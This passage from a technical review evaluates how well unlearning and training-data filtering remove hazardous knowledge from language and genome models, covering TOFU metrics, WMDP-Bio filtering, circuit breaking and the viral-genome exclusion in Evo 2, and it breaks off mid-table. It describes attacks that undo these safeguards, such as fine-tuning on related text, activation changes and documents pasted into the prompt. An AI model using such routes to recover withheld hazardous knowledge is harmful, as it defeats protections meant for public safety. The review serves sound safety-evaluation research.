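If a model assigns the wrong answers an average length-corrected probability of 0.4 and the correct paraphrase 0.8, the ratio is 0.5. A model without the knowledge should have a ratio nearer 1. The ratio uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. A safeguard that lowered all these probabilities by the same factor would leave the ratio unchanged but would raise the answer loss that Glarou and Jaggi used.

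Maini and colleagues then use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the truth ratios of the unlearned model and the retain model could come from the same distribution, and report the p-value as "forget quality". They chose the truth ratio partly because two models that never saw the facts can still give the answers different probabilities if they were trained with different random seeds. But the comparison introduces a new source of error. Cho, Hwang and colleagues report in *Reference-specific unlearning metrics can hide the truth* that forget quality depends heavily on which reference answers the evaluator chooses.

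### Scores before and after a disturbance

Wang and colleagues reasoned that a good score should depend on what a model knows and not on superficial features of its behaviour. They unlearned Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B with four methods and three amounts of forgotten data. The methods were:

- gradient ascent
- gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the other authors
- negative preference optimization, a gentler relative of gradient ascent whose push fades as the answer becomes improbable
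- training the model to reply that it doesn't know

They put the resulting models under four kinds of stress and calculated how well each score beforehand correlated with the same score afterwards. A high correlation means that the score ranks the models in much the same order under stress. One stress changed the prompt, for instance by having the answer open with "Absolutely! I know the answer!" Another replaced 5% of the tokens in the reference answers with random ones. The third, relearning, fine-tuned each model for one pass over the forgotten questions and answers. The fourth, probing, used a small added decoder to read answers from the model's middle layers.

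Under changed prompts and random tokens, perplexity was about as stable as extraction strength and exact memorization. Under relearning and probing, extraction strength did clearly better than the other two. ROUGE was the weakest score under relearning and the least stable under changed prompts and random tokens. A fifth score, the divergence between the model's predictions before and after unlearning, behaved much like perplexity. Perplexity did worst under probing on text that the models were supposed to remember, where its correlation was sometimes negative.

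Wang and colleagues themselves doubt that relearning is a fair test of a score, because it teaches the model the forgotten facts again. A suitable stress should change the model's behaviour without changing its knowledge. They therefore give most weight to changed prompts and probing. Probing may have a milder form of the same flaw, because they trained the decoder on all the invented authors, including the forgotten ones, so the decoder could have learned some of the answers itself.

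The objection matters even more for a test of recovered knowledge, where relearning is the attack. If one method hides facts and another removes them, the ranking of the two models can reverse after relearning, and even an accurate score would have a low correlation. Perplexity's weaker result under relearning therefore fits the earlier finding that starting loss poorly predicts resistance, but it doesn't show that perplexity is inaccurate when measured after the attack.

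Another result casts more doubt on likelihood as a measure of unlearning. When gradient ascent removed 5% of the authors from Llama 2 7B, extraction strength on those authors soon fell to zero, but the loss on them kept rising. By the end of unlearning, extraction strength on the authors that the model was supposed to remember had also fallen from 0.83 to zero, so the model could no longer complete anything. The later rise in loss therefore probably reflected damage to the whole model rather than further forgetting of the removed authors.

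To separate forgetting from damage, Wang and colleagues average the weights of the unlearned model with those of the original:

mixed weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × unlearned weights

They choose the largest α that keeps extraction strength on the other authors close to its original value (about 90% of it for Llama 2 7B). In the 5% experiment, gradient ascent and a version of it that penalizes changes in predictions about other authors had both reduced extraction strength on the forgotten authors to zero. After the adjustment, it rose to 0.70 for plain gradient ascent, close to the 0.77 measured before unlearning, but only to 0.10 for the penalized version. Plain gradient ascent had reached zero mostly through general damage to the model.

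An evaluator could do the same with hazardous passages by mixing the weights until the loss on control passages returns to normal, then comparing the loss on the hazardous ones. This requires the weights from before unlearning. The method wouldn't work for data filtering, because averaging two separately trained networks usually produces a useless one.

### Telling models with the facts from models without them

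Because a stable score can still be wrong, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, also tested whether each score could pick out the models that had seen the facts. They trained 60 versions of Llama 3.2 1B. Thirty were trained on the facts about the authors to be forgotten, some using the original answers and others using paraphrases or long biographies. The other thirty were trained on facts about only the remaining authors, and some were also trained on wrong answers or biographies of real celebrities. The formats varied so that a score couldn't succeed just by reflecting the style of the training text.

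They call the result faithfulness and measure it as the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen model with the facts scores higher than a randomly chosen one without them, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

They tested robustness on several hundred unlearned models, keeping only those that seemed to have forgotten the facts and had lost no more than 20% of their general ability. For relearning, they fine-tuned each unlearned model and a retain model on the forgotten facts and compared how much their scores rose:

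relearning robustness = rise in the retain model's score / rise in the unlearned model's score, capped at 1

If the retain model's probability rises by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.4, the result is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The unlearned model has relearned the facts faster than the retain model learned them for the first time, so the score before relearning did not detect all the remaining knowledge. For quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision (here 4 bits), the measure is the score before divided by the score after, again capped at 1. Quantization adds no knowledge, so a rise suggests that the earlier score was too low.

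In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) repeated the test on 150 unlearned models, using a formula that penalizes changes in both directions. They noticed that quantization can make a model write worse, which lowers ROUGE whether or not the model knows the facts, and that the original formula rewards this drop.

| Score | Faithfulness | Relearning | Quantization | Overall | Overall in Lee and colleagues |
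|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.46 |

In the original test, probability scored only 0.03 higher than ROUGE on faithfulness, which means little with 30 models on each side. It was much more robust to relearning but much less robust to quantization. The quantization figure is low partly because it is a ratio. Unlearning can push the probability of an answer close to zero, and a rise from 0.003 to 0.005 then gives the same 0.60 as a rise from 0.3 to 0.5. In the repeat, probability's quantization figure was 0.92, about the same as ROUGE's 0.93, and its overall score was far above ROUGE's. The milder formula explains some of that improvement, and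 the different set of models may explain the rest.

The truth ratio's faithfulness of 0.95 suggests that probability alone falls short mainly because it lacks a comparison. Both scores use the model's probabilities for given answers, but the truth ratio compares them with the probabilities of wrong answers, and it separates the two groups of models far better. Dorna and colleagues also tested a membership inference attack, which uses the model's loss to distinguish the forgotten questions from similar questions that no model had seen, and found a faithfulness of 0.93. This supports using control passages, since plain loss became more informative once the evaluator compared it with the loss on matched text.

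The truth ratio's low relearning figure means that the ratio jumped faster in unlearned models than in retain models, so the score at release had missed knowledge still in the weights. This is less of a problem for an evaluator who scores models after tampering and wants to see that jump. Faithfulness is the more relevant column for this purpose, but the 60 models used to test it had been neither unlearned nor attacked, so the test doesn't show how faithful any of these scores is on a tampered model.

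Lee and colleagues also propose a score based on a model's internal activations. They copy activations from the unlearned model into the original one and measure how far the probability of the correct answer falls. If the unlearned model's activations still encode the fact, the probability hardly changes. This score outperformed all 19 others, with 0.95 overall, but computing it requires both the original model and a retain model. Like Rathi and Radford, Lee and colleagues score only the relevant words. In the Montenegro example, scoring only "Historical" and "Fiction" would widen the gap between the two probabilities, from 0.94 and 0.70 to 0.90 and 0.21.

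### Perplexity of passages beside correct answers

The TOFU scores all concern answers to questions. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, compared question answering with the likelihood of whole passages. They applied gradient ascent to Llama 3.1 8B on small sets of Wikipedia passages, much of which the model had presumably learned in pretraining. They then measured perplexity on those passages, on other passages about the same subject and on passages about different subjects. For each group, they also wrote multiple-choice questions that the model had to answer without seeing the text.

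| Passages | Perplexity after / before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 |
| Same subject | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 |
| Other subjects | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 |

Accuracy fell most where perplexity rose most, but the two didn't change in proportion. The perplexity ratios correspond to increases in loss of roughly 1.6, 1.25 and 0.84 nats. The increase in loss was about a fifth smaller for other passages on the same subject than for the forgotten passages, while the drop in accuracy was three-fifths smaller. Even where perplexity rose fivefold, the model answered more than half the questions correctly. After gradient ascent, a model can therefore keep most of the knowledge it needs to answer questions despite a large rise in passage loss.

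Su and colleagues ran this check for one model and one unlearning method, and they don't treat it as a general validation of perplexity. The check was fairly easy because gradient ascent changes perplexity greatly. The two gentler methods in the same study raised perplexity on forgotten passages by at most 65%, and the researchers didn't test whether such small changes came with changes in accuracy.

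In an older experiment, perplexity and benchmark scores diverged. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, used gradient ascent to make GPT-Neo models forget short extracts from their training data. They measured perplexity on held-out samples that they weren't trying to remove, taken from the Pile, the large text collection that the models had trained on. The benchmark and dialogue figures after unlearning are averages over five runs, each removing 32 extracts.

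| Model | Perplexity on the Pile | Average of nine benchmarks | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 17.8 → 577.6 | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 |
| 1.3B | 11.5 → 15.8 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 |
| 2.7B | 10.4 → 17.9 | 52.3 → 52.0 | 11.5 → 11.1 |

In the largest model, perplexity rose by 72% while benchmark scores barely changed. Jang and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent spread probability more evenly over the vocabulary without changing which token was most likely. This raises perplexity but doesn't affect benchmarks that depend on the model's top choice. They left this explanation for later work to test.

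The dialogue scores measure word overlap between the models' replies and reference replies. After unlearning, the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept its benchmark average but lost about a quarter of its dialogue score, so unlearning had done harm that the benchmarks didn't show. Perplexity wasn't a reliable guide to that harm either, because it rose more in the largest model, whose dialogue score hardly fell. The smallest model got worse on every measure.

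### Private procedures instead of invented biographies

Extraction strength did best overall among the TOFU scores above, but it would be of little use on private passages. The TOFU models were trained on the reference answers for several passes, so a model that retained a fact could often repeat the answer word for word. An unpublished protocol isn't in any model's training data, so even a model with thorough knowledge of the subject would almost never finish a page of it in the expert's exact words. Its extraction strength would be near zero both before and after an attack. Likelihood still works because it gives partial credit when the model assigns the expert's word a reasonable probability but ranks another word higher.

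The idea behind the truth ratio transfers more easily. The experts who write a passage could also write a version with its critical quantities or materials changed, and the evaluator could compare the model's probabilities for the two. This adds to the experts' work, and the wrong details have to look plausible to someone who knows the field but not this procedure. If they are obviously absurd, a model with only ordinary scientific knowledge will assign the correct version a higher probability.

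The TOFU facts are also short and separate, so Montenegro's genre doesn't reveal her birthplace. In a real subject such as chemistry, a model with good general knowledge may work out a step of a procedure that it never learned. The models learned the invented facts in a brief round of fine-tuning, whereas models learn real subjects from many documents during pretraining. Dorna and colleagues accept that such benchmarks may not reflect how models realistically learn or unlearn.

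The generated answers in these comparisons are also a weak standard for judging likelihood, because they are scored with ROUGE, which counts shared words. Two correct protocols can have few words in common, and a protocol with one error that makes it fail can still match a correct one almost word for word. When probability does better than ROUGE on TOFU, that doesn't show it would do better than an expert who reads the answer and judges whether the procedure would work.

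## Biothreat proxy questions: scoring the answer instead of the passage

O'Brien and colleagues studied knowledge much closer to a real hazard than facts about invented authors or general medicine. They filtered text on bioweapons-related biology out of the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of the same kind of text. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public proxy consisting of the 1,273 biosecurity questions in WMDP. In one of their two test formats, they scored the answers by likelihood.

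### Training without biothreat papers

WMDP's developers also collected 24,453 scientific papers on the subjects that its biology questions cover. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract technical terms from most of these papers and kept 6,178 of the terms as a blocklist. Their strong filter drops every document that contains two or more of the terms. It removed about 8% of documents from the main stage of training and 9% from a shorter final stage with more scientific text. The weak filter does the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a classifier checks the flagged documents and restores those it classifies as harmless, so the filter removes only 5%. Every model was trained on 550 billion tokens, including the reference model, which was trained on unfiltered data.

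For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Like RMU, this method scrambles the internal activations of an already trained model on target-domain text. A second version adds latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations to bring out the unwanted knowledge, then trains the model to suppress it.

### Answering without seeing the question

Always picking the longest option gets 46% of WMDP-Bio questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues showed three other models the four options without the question, and they scored between 50% and 55%. The best model's training data ended in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out, so it could not have memorized the answers.

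All three models got 405 of the questions right without seeing the question. If their successes had been independent, they would all have been right on about 14% of the questions instead of 32%, so they evidently relied on many of the same cues. The researchers removed these 405 questions, and the remaining 868 form the robust set. The published figures imply that the three models' accuracy without the question is 27–34% on the robust set, so the removal eliminated most of the shortcut, though perhaps not all.

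The removed questions probably included some good ones. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, distinguishes two ways of answering from the options alone. Given Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model might pick the can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling, which takes knowledge. The strong filter lowered accuracy from 73% to 49% on the 405 removed questions, but only from 43% to 35% on the robust set. If shallow cues had been enough to answer the removed questions, filtering out biology should hardly have changed accuracy on them.

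Shortcuts may also distort scores after an attack. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 of WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions where the attack raised accuracy, and in 14% of the other seven. Seven questions is a very small sample, but the difference suggests that some of the apparent recovery came from better guessing.

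### Scoring each answer separately

The second repair hides the options. In this cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator runs the model four times, each time with a different option as the answer. Each option gets the average log-probability of its N tokens:

score = (1/N) × Σ log p(token i of the option | question, earlier tokens of the option)

This score is the answer likelihood with the sign reversed, so a higher score means a lower loss. The option with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Rathi and Radford scored their base models similarly on medical exams. Some questions make no sense without visible options, for example when one option is "all of the above". O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to find 197 of these, which left 1,076 for the cloze set.

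Dividing by N can change which answer wins. Suppose the question is which gas yeast gives off when it ferments sugar. A model gives the two tokens of "carbon dioxide" probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5. It gives the first token of "a mixture of nitrogen and oxygen" a probability of 0.05 and each of the other five 0.9.

| Answer | Tokens | Total probability | Average per token (geometric) |
|---|---|---|---|
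| carbon dioxide | 2 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| a mixture of nitrogen and oxygen | 6 | 0.03 | 0.56 |

The correct answer has a higher total probability but a lower average per token, because the wrong answer is easy to continue once it has begun. Using the total would instead favor shorter answers, since every extra token lowers it. Using the average could even make choosing the longest option a useful shortcut again, but that effect must have been weak in practice, because the model with the strong filter scored no better than chance on the cloze set.

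### Two formats, two rankings

EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the card published with the reference model, lists scores for the whole collection before any tampering. Guessing gives 25% in both formats.

| Model | Robust multiple choice | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% |
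| Circuit breaking with adversarial training | 27.4% | 24.4% |

With about a thousand questions, each score has a sampling error of roughly three points either way, so the two filters are close to tied. The differences between the question formats are larger than this error. On multiple choice, the filtered models keep at least half of the unfiltered model's margin above chance. On cloze, the weakly filtered model keeps about a sixth of the margin and the strongly filtered model keeps none. Plain circuit breaking looks better than filtering on multiple choice and worse on cloze.

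Visible options help a model that knows only general biology, because it can rule out the implausible ones. That would explain why the filtered models do better on multiple choice, and it makes cloze the better test of specific facts. But cloze is also harder. Even the unfiltered model is only 11 points above chance, so a filtered model could know a fair amount and still score 25%. Evaluators would lose less information if they also reported how far the correct answer's score was above or below those of the wrong answers, as the truth ratio did for invented authors.

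Practice with tests also affects the two formats differently. The last stage of training, which included millions of question-and-answer examples, raised the unfiltered model from 38.3% to 43.0% on multiple choice but only from 36.1% to 36.3% on cloze. The filtered models might therefore have scored lower only because filtering removed some of that practice. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on about 99,000 more multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the robust set, so the gap between them remained.

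Nobody compared either format with answers the models wrote themselves. According to EleutherAI, the models don't follow instructions and often repeat themselves, so grading their written answers would have worked badly. Likelihood scoring can test knowledge in models like these, which have had no chat training.

### After 305 million tokens

For the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the WMDP papers for two passes, or about 10,000 steps. One run took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. They ran the attack four times per model, twice updating all the weights and twice training only a small set of added weights.

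O'Brien and colleagues plot the scores after fine-tuning but don't give the values. They report that every model improved, but the filtered ones were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered one at the end. Circuit breaking failed after a small amount of fine-tuning. Because the unfiltered model also improved, a filtered model could stay below it and still pass the unfiltered model's starting score.

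This durability seems to conflict with the results on medicine, where Glarou and Jaggi undid document filtering with roughly 3,000 times less text. The studies differ in model size, subject, learning rate, optimizer and the level that counts as recovery. But a good part of the difference probably arises because one study measured passages and the other measured answers, since the medical models also reached parity on papers but not on correct answers.

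The attack on the biothreat models was also unusually favourable to the attacker, because the WMDP questions come from the same collection of papers as the fine-tuning text. That text could therefore teach the answers directly instead of uncovering hidden knowledge. In a later version of the paper, O'Brien and colleagues compared training on 150 million tokens of these papers with training on the same amount of text that their filter had removed. The papers raised scores more, especially on cloze, possibly because the question writers borrowed wording from them, which would make the correct options more probable as phrases.

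Fine-tuning on ordinary text gives better evidence about hidden knowledge. After training on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the filtered models' biothreat scores did not improve, but both versions of circuit breaking quickly stopped working. WikiText isn't about biothreats, so most of the recovered knowledge must have been in the weights already. Before this fine-tuning, the strong filter and circuit breaking with adversarial training both had cloze scores of 24.4%. Comparing the likelihoods of right and wrong answers at release was therefore no better than raw loss at distinguishing missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge.

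Some attacks raised scores without plausibly adding any knowledge. In one, the researchers searched for a single change to a model's internal activations that made it answer 32 practice questions correctly, then tested the change on other questions. The change worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions but failed on cloze questions. The researchers suspect that it improved the models' guessing. They also trained filtered models on deliberately false versions of the papers, which often raised the models' biothreat scores.

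O'Brien and colleagues don't regard 10,000 steps as a large attack, since anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands. They expect good text to be the scarcer resource. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely hazardous material would probably be harder to assemble.

### The missing loss curve

Fine-tuning works by lowering the loss on the training text, so the software must have calculated the loss on biothreat papers throughout the attack. The paper doesn't report this loss, before or after fine-tuning. It uses perplexity on biothreat material only to choose between answers in the cloze test, so it doesn't show whether passage likelihood would have agreed with the question scores.

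Another team could find out fairly easily, since the models are public and researchers can apply for access to the papers. The team would keep some of the papers out of the fine-tuning text, repeat the attack, and plot the loss on those papers beside cloze accuracy. If a filtered model's loss reached the unfiltered model's level while its cloze score stayed low, the result would be similar to the one on medicine, but in a subject much closer to the real concern.

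### What a question adds and what it costs

Answer likelihood is a compromise between passage likelihood and graded generation. It requires no generated text or grading, but the score depends on a particular question. If wrong answers are available for comparison, the evaluator can also check whether the model assigns a higher likelihood to the correct answer or just a high likelihood to any answer that uses the topic's vocabulary.

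Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, used the simpler form, without wrong answers, to test an unlearning method on WMDP-Bio. They measured the average probability per token of the correct answer on 95 questions and let the attacker fine-tune on paraphrased facts from other questions, which avoids the overlap in the previous experiment. They took the attacker's best result from ten passes over the text. Across three models and five datasets, their method lowered the probability of correct answers after the attack, relative to the original model, by 4 to 40 times as much as the best rival did. The exact factor deserves some caution because they also tuned every method to minimize this probability.

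Sondej and colleagues checked their forgetting results by having the models write answers and counting the words shared with the reference, and they report that the counts agreed with those results. This is one of the few comparisons of likelihood with generation on biothreat questions, though shared words are a crude measure of correctness. They also found that longer unlearning runs lowered answer probabilities before the attack but left the models less resistant to it, much like the high starting losses in the medical models.

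To get this extra information from a private test, experts would have to write questions, correct answers and believable wrong ones, and keep all of them secret. They couldn't reuse the two WMDP-Bio sets, because O'Brien and colleagues have published them. The score also depends on how the experts word the correct answer, and a wrong option can score higher than the correct one because its phrasing is more familiar.

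Laboratory procedures fit this format poorly. If the reference answer is a whole protocol, the score is close to passage likelihood with a question in front, and most of the tokens again measure phrasing. If the experts divide the protocol into short questions, each question has to describe the situation in which its step occurs, so the evaluator supplies the plan and the model only has to fill in a detail. The model could answer every question correctly and still be unable to put the steps in order or notice that one is missing.

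### Answers supplied in the prompt

All of these scores are closed-book, so the model has to rely on its weights. An attacker can also paste a scientific paper into the prompt or connect the model to a search tool. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of WMDP papers. The models answered each question once without the abstract and once with it.

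The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract and nearly as well as the unfiltered model with it. They lacked the facts but could still apply them when the abstract supplied them. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail even when the abstract contained the answer, because the method disrupts how the model processes biothreat text from any source. Fine-tuning overcame that protection too, and no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning followed by a test with the abstract provided.

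A closed-book likelihood test can't detect whether a model can use an answer supplied in its prompt. A filtered model and a model with both safeguards may have the same high loss on an answer, although only the filtered one can use a paper that supplies it. An evaluator can check for this difference by measuring the loss on the answer again with a relevant document in the prompt. The danger indicated by a low open-book loss depends on the document. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the document with a search tool could also read it without the model, which limits how much the model helps.

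## Viral genomes withheld from Evo 2: sequence likelihood beside prediction of function

O'Brien and colleagues filtered out papers about dangerous biology, while Brixi, Durrant and colleagues withheld genetic sequences from Evo 2. This open-weight model predicts DNA one base at a time, much as a language model predicts text, and was trained on 9.3 trillion bases. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, they explain that they left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) to avoid spreading the ability to design viruses that cause human disease. This case is the closest to a real hazard, although the genomes are public and DNA is a stand-in for hazardous prose.

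Brixi and colleagues ran three checks before releasing Evo 2. The model's perplexity was higher on dangerous viruses from the excluded group than on viruses that infect bacteria, which had stayed in the training data. Its likelihoods did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how well mutated proteins from human viruses work, though they did for bacterial and human proteins. When the researchers prompted the model with part of a viral protein, its continuation matched the real sequence about as well as a random sequence would. They took these results as signs that the exclusion had worked, but warned that further training might circumvent it.

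### Four letters and no prose style

DNA has four bases, so a model that guesses uniformly has a perplexity of 4, or a loss of 2 bits per base. Even good models do only slightly better on viral genomes. *ViroBench* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists losses for ten models on genome fragments of three lengths. The lowest loss was 1.87 bits per base, and on the shortest fragments five of the ten models did worse than uniform guessing. Because the best result beats uniform guessing by only about a tenth of a bit, small differences in loss matter more than they would for prose.

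A model can't lower its loss on a genome by learning how scientists write, as it can with a protocol, but a genome's likelihood still depends on more than function. *From Likelihood to Fitness* points out that likelihood also reflects ancestry and uneven sampling. A sequence can be probable because the databases contain many of its relatives, even if it works poorly. Two sequences that encode the same protein can also have different likelihoods, because most amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, have several three-letter DNA codes.

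The main advantage of DNA is that laboratories can measure its function without using a model. For many viral proteins, researchers have already published the measured effects of thousands of mutations.

### High perplexity without an exclusion

High perplexity on withheld sequences is expected if the exclusion worked, but it may have other causes. Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, studied models that predict hidden amino acids in proteins. There are 20 standard amino acids, so uniform guessing gives a perplexity of 20. One model had trained on both cellular and viral proteins, yet its median perplexity was 3.2 on cellular proteins and 15.3 on viral ones. Cellular proteins outnumbered viral proteins in the training data by about 119 to 1, and viral proteins evolve under different constraints.

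Cellular proteins released after the model was trained had a median perplexity of 5.3, much closer to the figure for familiar cellular proteins than to the viral one, so rarity isn't the whole explanation either. Perplexity seems to measure how closely a sequence resembles most of the training data, whether or not the model has seen that sequence.

An unfiltered Evo 2 might therefore also have had a fairly high perplexity on these viruses. Only comparison with a reference model could show how much of that perplexity the exclusion caused. Comparing different sets of sequences is a poor substitute. Ye and colleagues found that the largest Evo 2 model had a median loss of about 1.82 bits per base on viruses of humans and other primates. They describe this loss as relatively low, even though the developers had excluded such viruses from the training data.

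### Close relatives and distant ones

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tests how well the exclusion survives tampering. Its framework, BioRiskEval, measures a model's perplexity on the genomes of human viruses, how well its likelihoods rank mutations by their measured effects, and how well its internal activations predict virulence (the severity of the disease a virus causes).

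For the first measure, the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 on some of the withheld viruses and calculated its perplexity on others. Biologists group species into genera and genera into families, which gives a rough scale of how closely related two viruses are. In two tests, the researchers held out one species and fine-tuned on the rest of its genus. In two others, they held out a whole genus and fine-tuned on the rest of its family.

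| Held out | Fine-tuned on | Perplexity on the held-out viruses |
|---|---|---|
| One species, both tests | Rest of its genus | Soon fell to the level of harmless training data |
| One genus, first test | Rest of its family | Fell by about 20%, still above that level |
| One genus, second test | Rest of its family | No significant fall |

The distant groups showed less recovery even though the researchers fine-tuned for much longer. Although the model and the general method of attack were the same, an evaluator would conclude from the species tests alone that the exclusion fails almost at once, and from the last test alone that it holds. These tests show that the choice of held-out text can decide the result, but they cover only two families and one held-out group at each distance, so they can't show how quickly recovery fades as distance grows.

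Wei and colleagues don't find the quick recovery surprising, because species in one genus usually have very similar genomes. Much of the test sequence was in effect already in the fine-tuning data, with small changes. A private passage can have the same problem. If an expert's unpublished protocol differs from a published one in only a few details, fine-tuning on the published one will lower the loss on both. The experts would need to record the closest public text they know of for each passage, so that the evaluator can report the loss separately for passages that closely resemble public text and those that don't.

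Another difference is that Wei and colleagues judged recovery by comparing the tampered model's perplexity on viruses with the original model's perplexity on harmless DNA from its own training data, rather than with a reference model's perplexity on the same viruses. Some genomes are easier to predict because they are more repetitive. Perplexity on a virus could therefore fall to the harmless-DNA level while an unfiltered model would predict that virus far better, or stay above that level when there is little left to learn.

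### Ranking mutations by likelihood

The second measure tests whether likelihood says anything about function. Wei and colleagues used 16 published experiments in which laboratories had made many variants of a viral protein and measured how well each worked. They scored each variant by the log-probability of its DNA sequence:

score = Σ log p(base i | all bases before i)

They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the scores and the measurements. This correlation is 1 if the variants fall in the same order on both and 0 if the orders are unrelated. They ignored the sign, so chance alone gives an average slightly above zero.

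Before fine-tuning, the average correlation was 0.034. Fine-tuning on withheld viruses raised it to 0.164, close to the result for ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. ESM 2 is a weak reference for judging recovery, because a correlation of 0.164 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the ranking, and because ESM 2 reads proteins instead of DNA and used a different scoring formula. Wei and colleagues call the correlation modest and say it doesn't amount to a real-world threat. The correlation they measured may be somewhat too low, because the experiments list proteins and the researchers had to pick a DNA sequence encoding each mutation at random.

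Perplexity and this correlation are computed from the same probabilities, but one can change without the other. A gene of 300 bases with a perplexity of 3.8 has a total loss of about 400 nats. Two variants that differ by one mutation have nearly the same loss, and their ranking may depend on a difference of 2 or 3 nats. If fine-tuning lowers the loss of both by 50 nats, perplexity falls to about 3.2 and the ranking stays the same. Similarly, a model's average loss on a protocol can obscure how well it predicts the critical details.

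Researchers disagree about how consistently lower perplexity accompanies better prediction of function. *One protein is all you need* (2024) cites several studies in which models with lower perplexity on held-out proteins also better predicted structure or the effects of mutations. *ProGen2* (2022) had cautioned that perplexity shows how well a model captures its training distribution, which may not be a relevant measure of molecular fitness. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (2025) may reconcile these views. It reports that models predict the effects of mutations best when they give the unmutated protein a moderate likelihood. When that likelihood is extremely low or high, they score nearly all the protein's mutations alike. Lowering a very high perplexity should therefore improve predictions of function at first, but could make them worse past some point.

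### Reading the untouched model

Wei and colleagues also looked for functional information that the output probabilities don't show. They used linear probes, which predict a measured quantity from a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. Wang and colleagues had used probing to test how robust scores on invented authors were, whereas Wei and colleagues report the probe's accuracy as a result.

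Without fine-tuning, a probe on Evo 2 predicted the effects of mutations with a correlation of 0.159, about what the likelihood scores reached only after fine-tuning. When the researchers probed the fine-tuned models, the correlation hardly changed. Fine-tuning may therefore have brought information already in the activations into the output probabilities instead of teaching the model much about function. If so, the likelihood correlation of 0.034 before fine-tuning, like the developers' similar result, understated what the model contained.

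Before fine-tuning, the best probe for virulence reached a Pearson correlation of 0.46 with published measurements. Fine-tuning the model on related viruses sharply lowered perplexity but raised the best correlation by only 5%. Wei and colleagues conclude that perplexity may be a poor proxy for what a model encodes about virulence.

A probe learns from laboratory measurements, however, so some of its success comes from those and not from the model. To estimate how much, the researchers trained the same probes on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that nobody had trained on DNA sequences. The published percentages imply these correlations for Llama:

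| Prediction | Evo 2, untouched | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations | 0.159 | about 0.10 |
| Virulence | 0.46 | about 0.26 |

A model with no training in genomics thus achieved more than half of each correlation. Evo 2's advantage over Llama is much smaller than the headline figures, and it is a better estimate of what Evo 2's training contributed.

Distance between training and test data also matters for probes. The virulence measurements all come from one type of virus, and closely related strains may cause similarly severe disease. A probe that only recognized related strains could predict virulence fairly well without detecting anything that causes it. Wei and colleagues discuss a similar criticism of other genomic tests and reply that it doesn't directly apply to their own test, which predicts a continuous quantity from whole genomes. They add that the ability to generalize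 to held-out strains is itself the concern. A test that held out whole groups of related strains would answer the criticism better.

Bigot and colleagues did separate related sequences when they compared probes with perplexity, though their task, telling proteins of human viruses from cellular ones, is much easier than predicting what a viral protein does. With each classifier set to mistakenly flag at most 1% of cellular proteins, a probe on their largest ESMC model identified 96.7% of the viral proteins, while a classifier based on perplexity alone identified 39.2%. Probes also worked on ESM3-open, a model whose developers had excluded viral sequences. The results confirm that activations can hold information about a withheld group that perplexity does not capture.

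Some of this information may come from the data left after filtering. Bigot and colleagues found that larger models became much better at predicting certain viral families, and suggest that these families have proteins with counterparts in ordinary cells. Another DNA model classified viruses well without training on viral genomes, and Ye and colleagues suggest this is because host genomes contain remnants of old viral DNA. Evo 2 trained on many eukaryotic genomes, so its training data probably still contained such remnants.

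### A small change in likelihood and in function

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) independently tested the same exclusion. They fine-tuned one copy of Evo 2 on 110 genomes of harmful human viruses and a control copy on viruses that infect bacteria. They then measured perplexity on the 110 genomes and on 12 others they held out.

| Model | Median perplexity, 110 fine-tuning genomes | Median perplexity, 12 held-out genomes |
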